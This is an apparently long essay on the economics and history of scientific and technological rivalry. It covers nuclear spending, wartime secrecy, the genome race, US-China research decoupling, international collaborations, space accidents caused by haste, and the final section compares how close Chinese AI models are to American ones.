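The largest cost of the Cold War rivalry was the weapons. *Atomic Audit* (1998), led by Schwartz, was the first full attempt to add up American spending on nuclear weapons. The total from 1940 to 1996 was $5.48 trillion in 1996 dollars. Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Reckoning* puts this at about 29 per cent of all American military spending in those years.

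Research and construction of the bombs account for only a small part of the programme's total cost, which also includes the missiles, bombers and submarines that carried them. Physics Today also lists $937 billion for defending against other countries' nuclear weapons and $831 billion for targeting and control, and notes that the programme cost slightly more than welfare over the same period.

The civilian benefits of the wartime research office are among the best supported by evidence, and the office cost roughly a thousandth as much as the nuclear arsenal after adjusting for inflation. Most of the nuclear money was never meant to produce civilian technology, so judging it by that standard alone would be unfair. If the weapons prevented a war between the superpowers, they were worth an enormous amount, though nobody can show how likely that war would have been without them. But anyone who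 credits the rivalry with computers and satellites has to count the arsenal as well, because the same fear motivated the spending on both.

Schwartz finds that the arsenal grew far larger than many civilian and military leaders of the time thought necessary. He attributes this to causes including overreaction to the Soviet threat, secrecy, and politicians' wish to bring spending to their districts.

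Defence work also used up scientists' time. Around 1960 it accounted for roughly half of all American research and development. Training a new physicist takes years, so a sudden military programme has to recruit most of its staff from other work. During the war, Bush's office had more trouble finding researchers than money.

Moretti and colleagues' finding that defence funding increases private research doesn't rule this out. If an aerospace company hires 100 engineers with defence money, then 50 more at its own expense, aerospace research has grown by 150 people. Some of those engineers may have left firms that made medical equipment or farm machinery, and a study of the industries that received the money could miss that loss. The loss should shrink over time if higher pay and government scholarships persuade more students to become engineers, as American officials hoped when they expanded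 science education after Sputnik.

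## Secrecy and the loss of scientific exchange

Civilians can benefit from defence research only if they hear about it, and rivals often have good reason to keep their results secret.

Suppose a technology requires 12 separate results, and a laboratory can produce one a year. Two laboratories that divide the work and share their findings finish in six years. If they keep their results secret, each has to produce all 12, so the second laboratory doubles the cost without saving any time. Rivalry might make both work 50 per cent faster, but they would still need eight years. Rivalry would have to double their speed to make up for the lost exchange.

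Real research rarely divides so neatly, and without the rivalry perhaps nobody would have paid for the second laboratory. Some rivalries also encourage openness. Scientists usually get credit for a discovery by publishing it first, so a race between them can bring results out sooner. But a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of an enemy gains little from a discovery that helps both sides equally, which is why Portugal and Spain hid their best sea charts.

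### The boycott of German science

In 1914 the First World War cut Allied scientists off from those in Germany and the other Central Powers. The loss was serious because German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used the break to measure how much researchers depend on the best foreign work.

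Date stamps in Harvard's library show how far the exchange had collapsed. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the First World War and about 500 days in 1917. The delivery time for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that lasted until 1926. All international conferences excluded German scientists in 1919, and about half still did in 1924 and 1925.

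In 160 leading journals, citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations to recent research from home. Scientists kept citing the enemy's pre-war research about as much as before, which suggests that they hadn't seen the newer papers, rather than that they refused to cite them out of patriotism.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had relied on the other camp's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. After 1914 the output of American biochemists, who had relied on the other camp, fell by about 30 per cent relative to that of American biologists, who had relied on research from home. Scientists who had depended on the other camp also did less work that earned Nobel nominations and coined fewer of the new terms that later appeared in patents.

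Most of the damage came from losing access to a small number of papers. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. The most productive scientists also lost far more than the rest.

War disrupts science in other ways too, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, who did the most weapons work, and allowed for different trends in each camp and field. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found the affected scientists had not died in unusual numbers. The 30 per cent is a difference between two groups, so it doesn't mean American science as a whole shrank by that much. If the biologists lost something too, the figure understates the harm.

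The war also widened access to some knowledge. The United States licensed German patents to American firms without the patent holders' consent, and Iaria and colleagues cite Moser and Voena's finding that the licensing increased American patenting in the 1930s.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

In the Second World War, the American government kept inventions from its own companies as well as from the enemy. A law of July 1940 let the Patent Office order applicants to keep an invention secret. The office withheld the patent while the order lasted. Anyone who disobeyed risked losing the patent and, from 1941, up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 such orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications. In computing and communications, which included radar, the share was between a quarter and a third at the height of the war.

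Officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret, so later patents cited these more often than others, and a simple comparison would make secrecy look helpful. To avoid this problem, Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the government's lifting of nearly all the remaining secrecy orders on one day, 30 November 1945. By then, an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared each secret invention with other inventions of the same type and year.

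Among firms without government research contracts, secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and then it faded. Secrecy seems to have deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions, but other inventors eventually returned to the ideas.

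Gross found no such effect for firms that held research contracts with the wartime research office, possibly because they could get permission to share secret work with military suppliers. The government's research programme therefore helped its contractors, but its secrecy rules held back some other firms. Small firms without a contract were the most likely to stop patenting in the fields where they had received many secrecy orders, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents, though Gross thinks that is less likely for small firms.

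Products based on secret patents also appeared late. The chemical company Du Pont received more secrecy orders than any other firm in its industry. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 they were as common as terms from other patents.

The orders kept the inventions secret, as the government wanted. New words from the secret patents became common in books and other patents only after the war. Delaying Germany's radar by a year could easily have justified delaying some American companies by several years, though nobody has measured how much the orders slowed the enemy. The case for secrecy is much weaker when the rival is a commercial competitor, because a competitor's progress also benefits consumers.

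### The race for the human genome

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the whole sequence of human DNA by 2005. From 1996 its laboratories had to post each new stretch online within 24 hours. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to do the same within three years. The public project then brought its target forward to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft first. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped at the draft, and the public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003.

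The Human Genome Project finished two years before its original deadline of 2005. Williams (2010) reports in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that many observers credit Celera with this acceleration. The race may be only part of the reason, because much faster sequencing machines came onto the market in 1998, and the company that owned Celera also sold them to the public laboratories. However, large public projects often miss their deadlines, so without Celera the sequence might have come later than 2005. Although the sequence was described as complete, about 8 per cent of the genome remained unread until 2022.

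Secrecy was one-sided in this race, because Celera could download everything the public project found but restricted the use of its own data. Companies needed a licence to develop a product from a gene that only Celera had sequenced. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Venter explained that they "didn't want to wait for it". Their payments are unusually direct evidence that getting the data sooner was valuable.

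Williams measured what these restrictions did to later research. Celera held 1,682 genes for up to two years. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of them to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Medical tests used 3 per cent of Celera's genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

Part of this gap arose because the public project had already picked out many of the genes that looked most useful for medicine. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the two groups had looked equally promising beforehand. Research on each group increased when its genes became free, but knowledge of how the second group's genes were linked to traits stayed behind by roughly the extra year that Celera had held them. Across all the tests, Celera's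 restrictions reduced later research and products by about 20 to 30 per cent.

This was a large effect on a small part of the genome. Celera's genes were about 6 per cent of the total, so if they were as valuable as the rest, losing a quarter of the research on them would reduce the value of all genome research by about 1.5 per cent. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, getting all of that research four months sooner would make up for the loss. If Celera brought the sequence forward by at least a year, the benefit of the race probably outweighed the harm from secrecy, though this leaves out the money Celera spent.

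The country could also have had fast sequencing without secrecy. Williams suggests that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its gene sequences immediately. Parliament similarly made John Harrison explain his timekeeper before paying him.

### The United States and China

By the 2010s the United States and China were each other's largest partners in research. The relationship worsened from about 2016. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, and it prosecuted several academics under the initiative before ending it in 2022. China had its own programmes to bring scientists home and rely less on foreign technology. American officials had real reasons for concern, including corporate espionage and Chinese demands that foreign companies hand over technology.

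The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, which analyzes more than 7 million papers, finds that joint work on 74 important technologies peaked in 2019. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in just over a quarter by 2024. In a study of 1.4 million AI publications, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe 2022 to 2025 as a "strategic bifurcation" after a peak in collaboration.

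Fewer joint papers don't necessarily mean less progress. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) looked for effects of US-China tensions on where students went, what scientists read and how much they published. They used names to identify ethnically Chinese researchers, then compared changes in this group after 2016 with changes among other researchers.

Ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States. The drop was larger among students from the best universities. Most of those who stayed away seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries, since the share enrolling in China did not rise. Flynn and colleagues estimate that American universities lost about 5,760 Chinese doctoral students in science and technology between 2016 and 2019.

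Researchers compared how often teams in China cited American and British papers, to account for Chinese scientists relying less on foreign research in general as their own improved. The share of references to American work fell by about 6.5 per cent, and by more for the newest and most influential papers. American teams cited Chinese research about as often as before, which was not much. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) also finds that China cites American research far more than the reverse.

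So far the measured losses from the separation are mostly American, even though China was drawing more on the other side's work. Chinese scientists who had relied heavily on American research published about as much as similar colleagues who had relied on British research. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States published 8 to 11 per cent less than before, relative to their colleagues, and were 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. Many of these changes began before the main government measures and affected people with no professional ties to China, so Flynn and colleagues attribute them largely to a hostile atmosphere.

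Their data end in 2019, and the harm to Chinese research may take longer to appear. A count of papers also can't show whether the restrictions kept military technology out of Chinese hands, which was one of their purposes. But the small effect in China is plausible, because anyone with an internet connection can now read most new papers within days. During the First World War, citations between the opposing sides fell by 85 per cent.

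Later data show that American losses continued. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 6,926 scientists in the United States who had often written papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators all came from other countries. After 2019 the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the second. Many scientists changed topics to protect their funding. This helped on average, but not in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology, nor for younger scientists or those of Asian descent.

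Some research seems to have disappeared rather than moved between the United States and China. In fields where the US National Institutes of Health investigated scientists' links with China, both countries published less in 2019 and 2020 compared with the rest of the world, according to SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a Stanford summary of work by Jia, Roberts and colleagues.

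The separation may soon go much further. The US government plans to stop federal money from supporting any research with China, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites the Washington Post. A 2011 law already restricts NASA in this way. The government intended the new rule to take effect in December 2026, after Congress delayed it from October. The proposal drew nearly half a million public comments, and about 88 per cent of the 50,000 the Post analysed were negative.

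### What countries have built together

In 1954 twelve European countries founded CERN, a laboratory near Geneva for research on subatomic particles. Its treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. Members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, so even small countries can use machines that none of them could afford alone.

The largest of these machines is the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together in a 27-kilometre ring. For decades, physicists had wanted to know why some particles have mass while particles of light do not (Song 2026, *A new Trump rule could exclude U.S. scientists from critical discoveries*). CERN's members approved the collider in 1994 and planned to start it in 2005. It first ran in September 2008, broke down nine days later and needed 14 months of repairs. In July 2012 physicists announced that they had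 found the Higgs boson, a particle that the leading theory of mass had predicted in the 1960s. CERN itself spent about 4.3 billion Swiss francs on materials, and institutions around the world paid for most of the detectors.

The United States had tried to build a collider with almost three times the energy of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. President Ronald Reagan backed the Superconducting Super Collider in 1987, a few years after CERN had beaten American laboratories to two important discoveries. Its estimated cost rose from about $4.4 billion to $11 billion, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. CERN had an advantage because it could reuse an existing tunnel, while the Americans were starting from nothing in Texas. But national standing had also been one of the American project's main attractions, and this became a weaker argument for it after the Soviet Union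 collapsed.

CERN kept competition by having two teams search for the Higgs separately, each with its own detector costing about 500 million francs. They announced their results on the same day. CERN deliberately duplicated the work because no other laboratory had a machine that could check the discovery.

The International Space Station took longer and cost far more than planned. Reagan proposed an American-led station in 1984, to be ready within a decade for about $8 billion. By 1993 NASA had spent more than that without launching any of it, and the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the project. Russia joined later that year. Congress had resisted a joint Moon landing with the Soviet Union thirty years earlier, but in 1994 the House voted to continue the station by a margin of more than a hundred, partly because the partnership would give Russian rocket engineers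 an alternative to selling missiles.

The first module of the International Space Station reached orbit in 1998, almost 15 years after Reagan's speech, whereas Apollo had landed on the Moon eight years after Kennedy's. Russia's shortage of money delayed a key module by about two years, and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 delayed the station further. The partners finished most of the assembly in 2011, and common estimates of the total cost exceed $100 billion. Crews have lived on the station continuously since 2000 and have learned a great deal about how long flights affect the body. It's hard to argue that the scientific results alone justified the price.

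Joint projects can be slow because every partner wants a share of the work and a say in the design. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France that seven partners agreed to build in 2006, was supposed to start operating in 2016. In 2024 its managers postponed the start of research to 2034. Joint projects are also hard to stop. NASA spends about $3 billion a year on the International Space Station, and the United States has moved the station's planned retirement from 2016 to 2020, then to 2024 and 2030. Commitments to partners also protect useful projects from sudden cuts like those that ended Apollo.

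Rivalry also led governments to fund much of what these projects were built on. CERN's founders wanted to stop European physicists from leaving for America, and governments were willing to fund nuclear physics partly because it had produced the atomic bomb. Reagan's space station was an answer to Soviet ones, and the Russians had originally built one of its central modules for a successor to their own station, Mir. Neither project shows how much countries would have spent on particle physics or spaceflight if they had never competed. They are better evidence that former rivals can pool what they have already learned.

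Political conflicts can still end a partnership. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. The space station partnership survived the same war, largely because the Russian section does much of the work of keeping the station in orbit and the American section supplies most of its electricity. China, which American law had kept out of the partnership, completed its own station in 2022.

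## Haste, accidents and misjudged rivals

When competitors work in secret, each has to guess how close the others are to finishing. Another month of checking improves a team's work but also gives a rival time to finish first, so a team that fears losing has a reason to stop checking and release what it has.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a scientist can spend 6, 12 or 18 months on a project, and a rival may publish the same result first. The expected reward is the value of the work multiplied by the scientist's expected share of the credit.

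| Months of work | Value of the result | Chance the rival is first | Expected reward with no rival | Expected reward if second place earns half | Expected reward if second place earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70 | 10% | 70 | 67 | 63 |
| 12 | 90 | 35% | 90 | 74 | 59 |
| 18 | 98 | 60% | 98 | 69 | 39 |

A scientist with no rival should take 18 months. With a rival, the best choice is 12 months if second place earns half the credit and 6 months if second place earns nothing. In the last case, the result is worth 70 instead of 98 to everyone who uses it.

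In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) extend this kind of model by letting scientists choose which projects to enter. Promising projects attract more competitors, which gives scientists more reason to rush them. If that is right, scientists will be least careful when they work on the most important questions in their field.

### Speed and quality in structural biology

Testing this prediction requires measuring the quality of scientists' work separately from the importance of their topic. Structural biology is one of the few fields where this is possible. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing protein crystals, firing X-rays at them and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. More time can produce better crystals and a better fit.

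Researchers deposit their protein models in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one by the same rules. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores: how detailed the data are, how well the model fits the data, and how often the model bends the protein at implausible angles. The archive's dates show when two teams were working on the same protein at once. To estimate how promising a project looked at the start, they predicted its citations from facts already known, such as the type of protein and how many papers had discussed it.

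They then compared projects near the top of this range with projects near the bottom. About 10 per cent of the promising projects ended in a race, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Teams finished the promising projects about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years, but their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that is a drop from the median to about the 24th percentile.

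Important proteins might simply be harder to study. Adjusting for the size of the protein barely changed the result, but size is only one source of difficulty. A better test uses publicly funded groups whose job was to add many different structures to the archive. They published only 19 per cent of their structures in journals, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they had much less reason to care about being first. The two kinds of laboratory did equally good work on unpromising proteins, but the ordinary laboratories did worse work on promising ones. The comparison implies that competition cut more than four months from promising projects and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The true effect may be larger, because the public groups probably cared somewhat about being first too.

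Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, randomly telling some that another team was probably doing the same project. Those told of a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who thought they were alone. Their planned quality checks fell by only 3.4 per cent, though scientists may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they would skip checks. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers.

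Rushed work does less harm if others can build on it. If a naturalist publishes a survey of 350 bird species instead of 700, somebody else can add the rest. But a poor protein structure usually has to be redone with a new crystal. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. In the meantime, many structures are too poor for designing drugs.

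Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 for each repeat. Other assumptions about the price of a repeat widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The lower figures are more convincing, because the higher ones count about 55,000 repeated structures, of which only about 20,000 improved on the original. All of these figures leave out the extra effort that rivalry may have encouraged and the value of having a first version sooner, so they don't measure the net cost of competition.

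The field once had an informal custom that limited the rush. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it finish without competition. Growing crystals depends heavily on luck, so several attempts are useful, but the later modelling mostly takes patience. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

Some of the haste may come from exaggerated fear. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) covers 1,611 races in which the losing team had already completed its structure when the winner published. The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winning ones, or 44 per cent of the two papers' total. Structural biologists expected them to receive 59 per cent fewer. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when it was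 about 3 per cent.

In the example above, 18 months would still be the best choice with a penalty of 21 per cent, but a penalty of 59 per cent would make it 12. Scientists who overestimate the penalty may therefore rush when the real rewards don't justify it. They do have some reason to fear losing, because losing scientists also received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and beginners received 34 per cent fewer.

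### The Apollo 1 fire

Haste in a space programme can kill people. On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in a sealed Apollo capsule on the ground. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and many materials burn fiercely in those conditions. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical fault. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove, and the rising pressure held it shut. All three men died from breathing toxic gases.

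The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* contains several signs of hurry. The contractor, North American Aviation, had delivered the capsule with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and another 623 orders were issued after delivery. Test staff got 209 pages of revised procedures the evening before the test and four more pages the next morning. The board concluded that the late revisions did not contribute to the fire but had kept staff from learning the procedure properly.

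The most direct evidence is NASA head James Webb's testimony in the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968). He said the redesigned capsule included improvements, such as removing as much combustible material as possible, that NASA had known about before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule".

Nobody had classified the test as hazardous, and schedule pressure doesn't explain why. The committee blamed overconfidence, because NASA had used pure oxygen for years without a disaster. The slow hatch was deliberate, because engineers feared that a quick-opening one might open by accident in space. Days after the Apollo fire, two airmen died in a pure-oxygen fire in an Air Force test chamber in Texas, so people who were not preparing a Moon landing had evidently underestimated the danger too.

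Cost was another source of pressure besides the Soviet Union. *Searching for Order*, a chapter of NASA's history of the Apollo spacecraft, reports that George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, argued that a slower pace would cost more because NASA would have to pay its workforce for longer. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* mentions a book that accused NASA of putting speed above safety, but finds plenty of evidence that schedules were not the only factor. Rivalry with the Soviets helped set the deadline, which helps explain why NASA put off improvements it knew about. But even in a slower programme, NASA could have failed to recognise the danger.

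After the fire, NASA classified every test in pure oxygen as hazardous, set up a separate flight safety office and required emergency equipment at the launch pad. Engineers designed a quick-opening hatch and strictly limited flammable materials in the cabin. NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost rose by $472 million, or about 2 per cent, mostly because the launch schedule lengthened. The first crew flew in October 1968, about twenty months later than planned. Astronauts still reached the Moon before the deadline, so NASA evidently had time to make the capsule safer.

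Two senators on the committee, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, feared that serious management problems might never have come to light without the disaster. They also argued that a landing after 1969 would not be a serious setback if the delay made it safer. The full committee agreed that safety should come before the target date but defended having one, because without one the programme would take ever more time and money.

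Studying only accidents would make haste look more dangerous than it is, because some hasty decisions succeed. In December 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, although some of the rocket's engines had failed on its previous test flight. The lunar lander was late, and American intelligence suggested that the Soviets might soon send their own crew around the Moon. The mission went almost perfectly.

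### The Soyuz 1 crash

The crash of Soyuz 1, three months after the Apollo fire, shows a stronger link between rivalry and haste. By early 1967 no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for almost two years, while NASA had completed ten crewed flights of its Gemini spacecraft. Soviet leaders wanted a spectacular mission in which two Soyuz craft would dock and exchange crew members. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* recounts that all three uncrewed test flights had gone badly. One craft was lost during its return, another's rocket exploded on the launch pad, and the third came down with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake.

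Most of the engineers still recommended flying with a crew. At least three senior figures objected at different stages, and the majority overruled them. Nikolai Kamanin, the commander of cosmonaut training, told Polish radio in March that the Apollo astronauts had died because of American haste, and that the Soviets were in no such hurry.

Vladimir Komarov took off alone on 23 April. A solar panel did not open and part of the steering system failed, so controllers cancelled the second launch and ordered him home. The next day his main parachute stuck in its container. The reserve parachute then tangled with a smaller one that was still attached, and Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground.

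The official inquiry concluded that air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the container and trapped the parachute. Four test drops from aircraft had not revealed the fault. The uncrewed flights could not have revealed it either, because only the third craft got far enough to use its parachute, and the hole in its heat shield had let the pressure equalise. The best evidence that haste mattered is that one more uncrewed flight, with an intact cabin, would probably have exposed the fault without killing anyone. The second Soyuz probably had the same fault, so its three-man crew might have died too if controllers had not cancelled the launch.

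The political calendar added to the pressure. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*, the mission would have coincided with a meeting of Soviet-bloc leaders, shortly before the May Day holiday. But Vasily Mishin, who led the design bureau, later denied that deadlines had caused his staff to make mistakes, saying that no supervisor would have approved the flight without being sure of his own system. Mishin had an obvious interest in saying so, though even the people who objected had not foreseen a parachute failure.

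An unofficial theory also ties the parachute fault to late work. RussianSpaceWeb's *Investigation into the Soyuz-1 accident* describes a claim by the engineer Boris Chertok that the covers for the parachute containers weren't ready when workers baked the capsule's heat-resistant coating, which could have let sticky material inside. Another leading designer, Konstantin Feoktistov, doubted this because the production records did not support it.

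The inquiry recommended a larger, cone-shaped container with polished walls, a separate release for the small parachute, and photographs of each stage of packing. The next crewed Soyuz flew eighteen months later, and newer versions of the craft still carry crews. In 1971, however, three cosmonauts died when a valve opened early and let the air out of their Soyuz.

### The German atomic bomb

The Americans and Soviets were at least right in 1967 that each had a serious rival. The United States had earlier built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first, though Germany had made little effort to do so.

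The fear of a German bomb was natural, since German chemists had discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. The German army began uranium research in 1939. In 1942 James Conant, one of the leaders of American wartime research, thought Germany might be a year ahead. Nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work first, so the United States pursued several at once. The programme, known as the Manhattan Project, cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak.

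Early in 1942, however, the German army had decided that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war. German physicists kept working on a small reactor, which never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Their whole effort cost perhaps a thousandth as much as the American one.

By early 1944, British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large-scale bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not ready to rely on that conclusion. Late that year, an American team following the advancing armies found papers in Strasbourg that convinced its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, that there was no German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he heard this, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States was still fighting Japan, and the factories were close to producing enough material for a bomb. Germany surrendered two months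 before the first test in July 1945.

The Germans, by contrast, underestimated their rivals. Heisenberg and other captured physicists at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima because they had assumed they were ahead. The Germans therefore had one less reason to hurry than the Americans, who had hurried because they overestimated their opponent.

Even an imagined rival can speed up a technology. Without the fear of a German atomic bomb, the United States would have had far less reason to spend so much on an unproven weapon during a war, and the bomb would probably have arrived years later.

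### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more nuclear-armed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that this belief came from comparing the missiles America planned to build with those it expected the Soviets to have. In 1958, American analysts estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 within a few years. In 1961 they had only a handful ready to fire. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and slow to prepare for launch, so Soviet leaders built very few and waited for better ones. American analysts had a reasonable idea of what Soviet factories could produce, but not of what Soviet leaders had decided to build.

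People on both sides had reasons to believe or repeat the high figures. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, consistently gave the highest estimates. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* of September 1961 notes that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength", although most of the Soviet Union's ability to attack the United States lay in bombers and submarine-launched missiles.

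The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the agencies' estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It puts more blame on the impression that Soviet missile tests and space flights made on analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA was defending its own record, but Sputnik did alarm people who had not read the secret estimates.

Caution also pushes estimates upwards, because predicting too few enemy missiles may leave the country open to attack, while predicting too many wastes money. It is also much easier to show that a missile base exists than that no others do. The Soviets made a similar mistake about biological weapons. After President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, many Soviet officials assumed that it had continued in secret, which helped them justify a huge programme of their own.

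Better intelligence quickly corrected the missile estimates. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. The first successful spy satellites, called Corona, began work that August, according to the National Security Archive. A CIA essay says human spies and intercepted communications also helped close the information gap by late 1961. The September estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*, reports the first definite sighting of Soviet ICBM bases. The agencies now estimated that the Soviets had no more than 25 ICBMs, according to the encyclopedia entry *Missile gap*.

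In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was ahead. It still ordered 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles, partly because Congress and the Air Force would have resisted a smaller number. The Soviets then built missiles quickly and had more ICBMs than the United States by about 1970. The mistaken belief that the United States was behind had helped start this race. Satellites later made the race easier to limit, because each side could count the other's launchers when the two countries agreed to cap them in 1972.

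### When racing was still reasonable

A decision can be reasonable even if it rests on a belief that turns out to be false. Suppose a German monopoly on the atomic bomb would have done the Allies $200 billion of harm. Spending $2 billion was then worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a monopoly by more than one percentage point, and in 1942 a well-informed person could easily have believed that it would. The full calculation should also include the harm that a hurried programme might cause, but the prospect of a Nazi victory was bad enough to justify considerable risk.

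The case for the missile build-up is weaker. The CIA calls the early estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and a government that had just been surprised by Sputnik had grounds for caution. But Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap while in office, partly because spy-plane photographs had shown no sign of large missile deployments. By the end of 1961 the evidence against the gap was much stronger, and most of the Minuteman missiles were not yet in place.

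Both programmes kept going after their original justification had largely disappeared. By then they had factories, staff and political supporters, and officials could find other reasons to continue. Information about a rival is therefore most valuable before a government commits to a large programme. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told a private audience that satellite photographs had shown how wrong the old estimates were, and that the United States had been building things it didn't need to build.

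## Rivalry among AI companies and states

Two overlapping races are now under way in artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, compete for customers and investors. The United States and China compete to lead the world in AI, and both rely on companies for most of the work. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American labs with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns attracting attention.

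### How close the competitors are

Analysts usually express China's position as a lag in months, by working out how long ago an American model first reached a Chinese model's test score. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which tests models for the US government, did it for V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Britain's AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of frontier models with those of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports the results.

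| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023, on average | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in US government tests, spring 2026 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own choice of tests | about 2 months |
| Open-weight models at hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight models at hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The choice of tests makes a big difference. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and included some unpublished ones that DeepSeek could not have trained its model to pass. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 therefore has about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50 per cent chance of solving.

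Other measures make the race look almost tied. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, puts it at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. But easy tests can hide a large difference in ability. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by only 96 to 90 per cent on a set of science questions, but by 78 to 44 per cent on translating software between programming languages.

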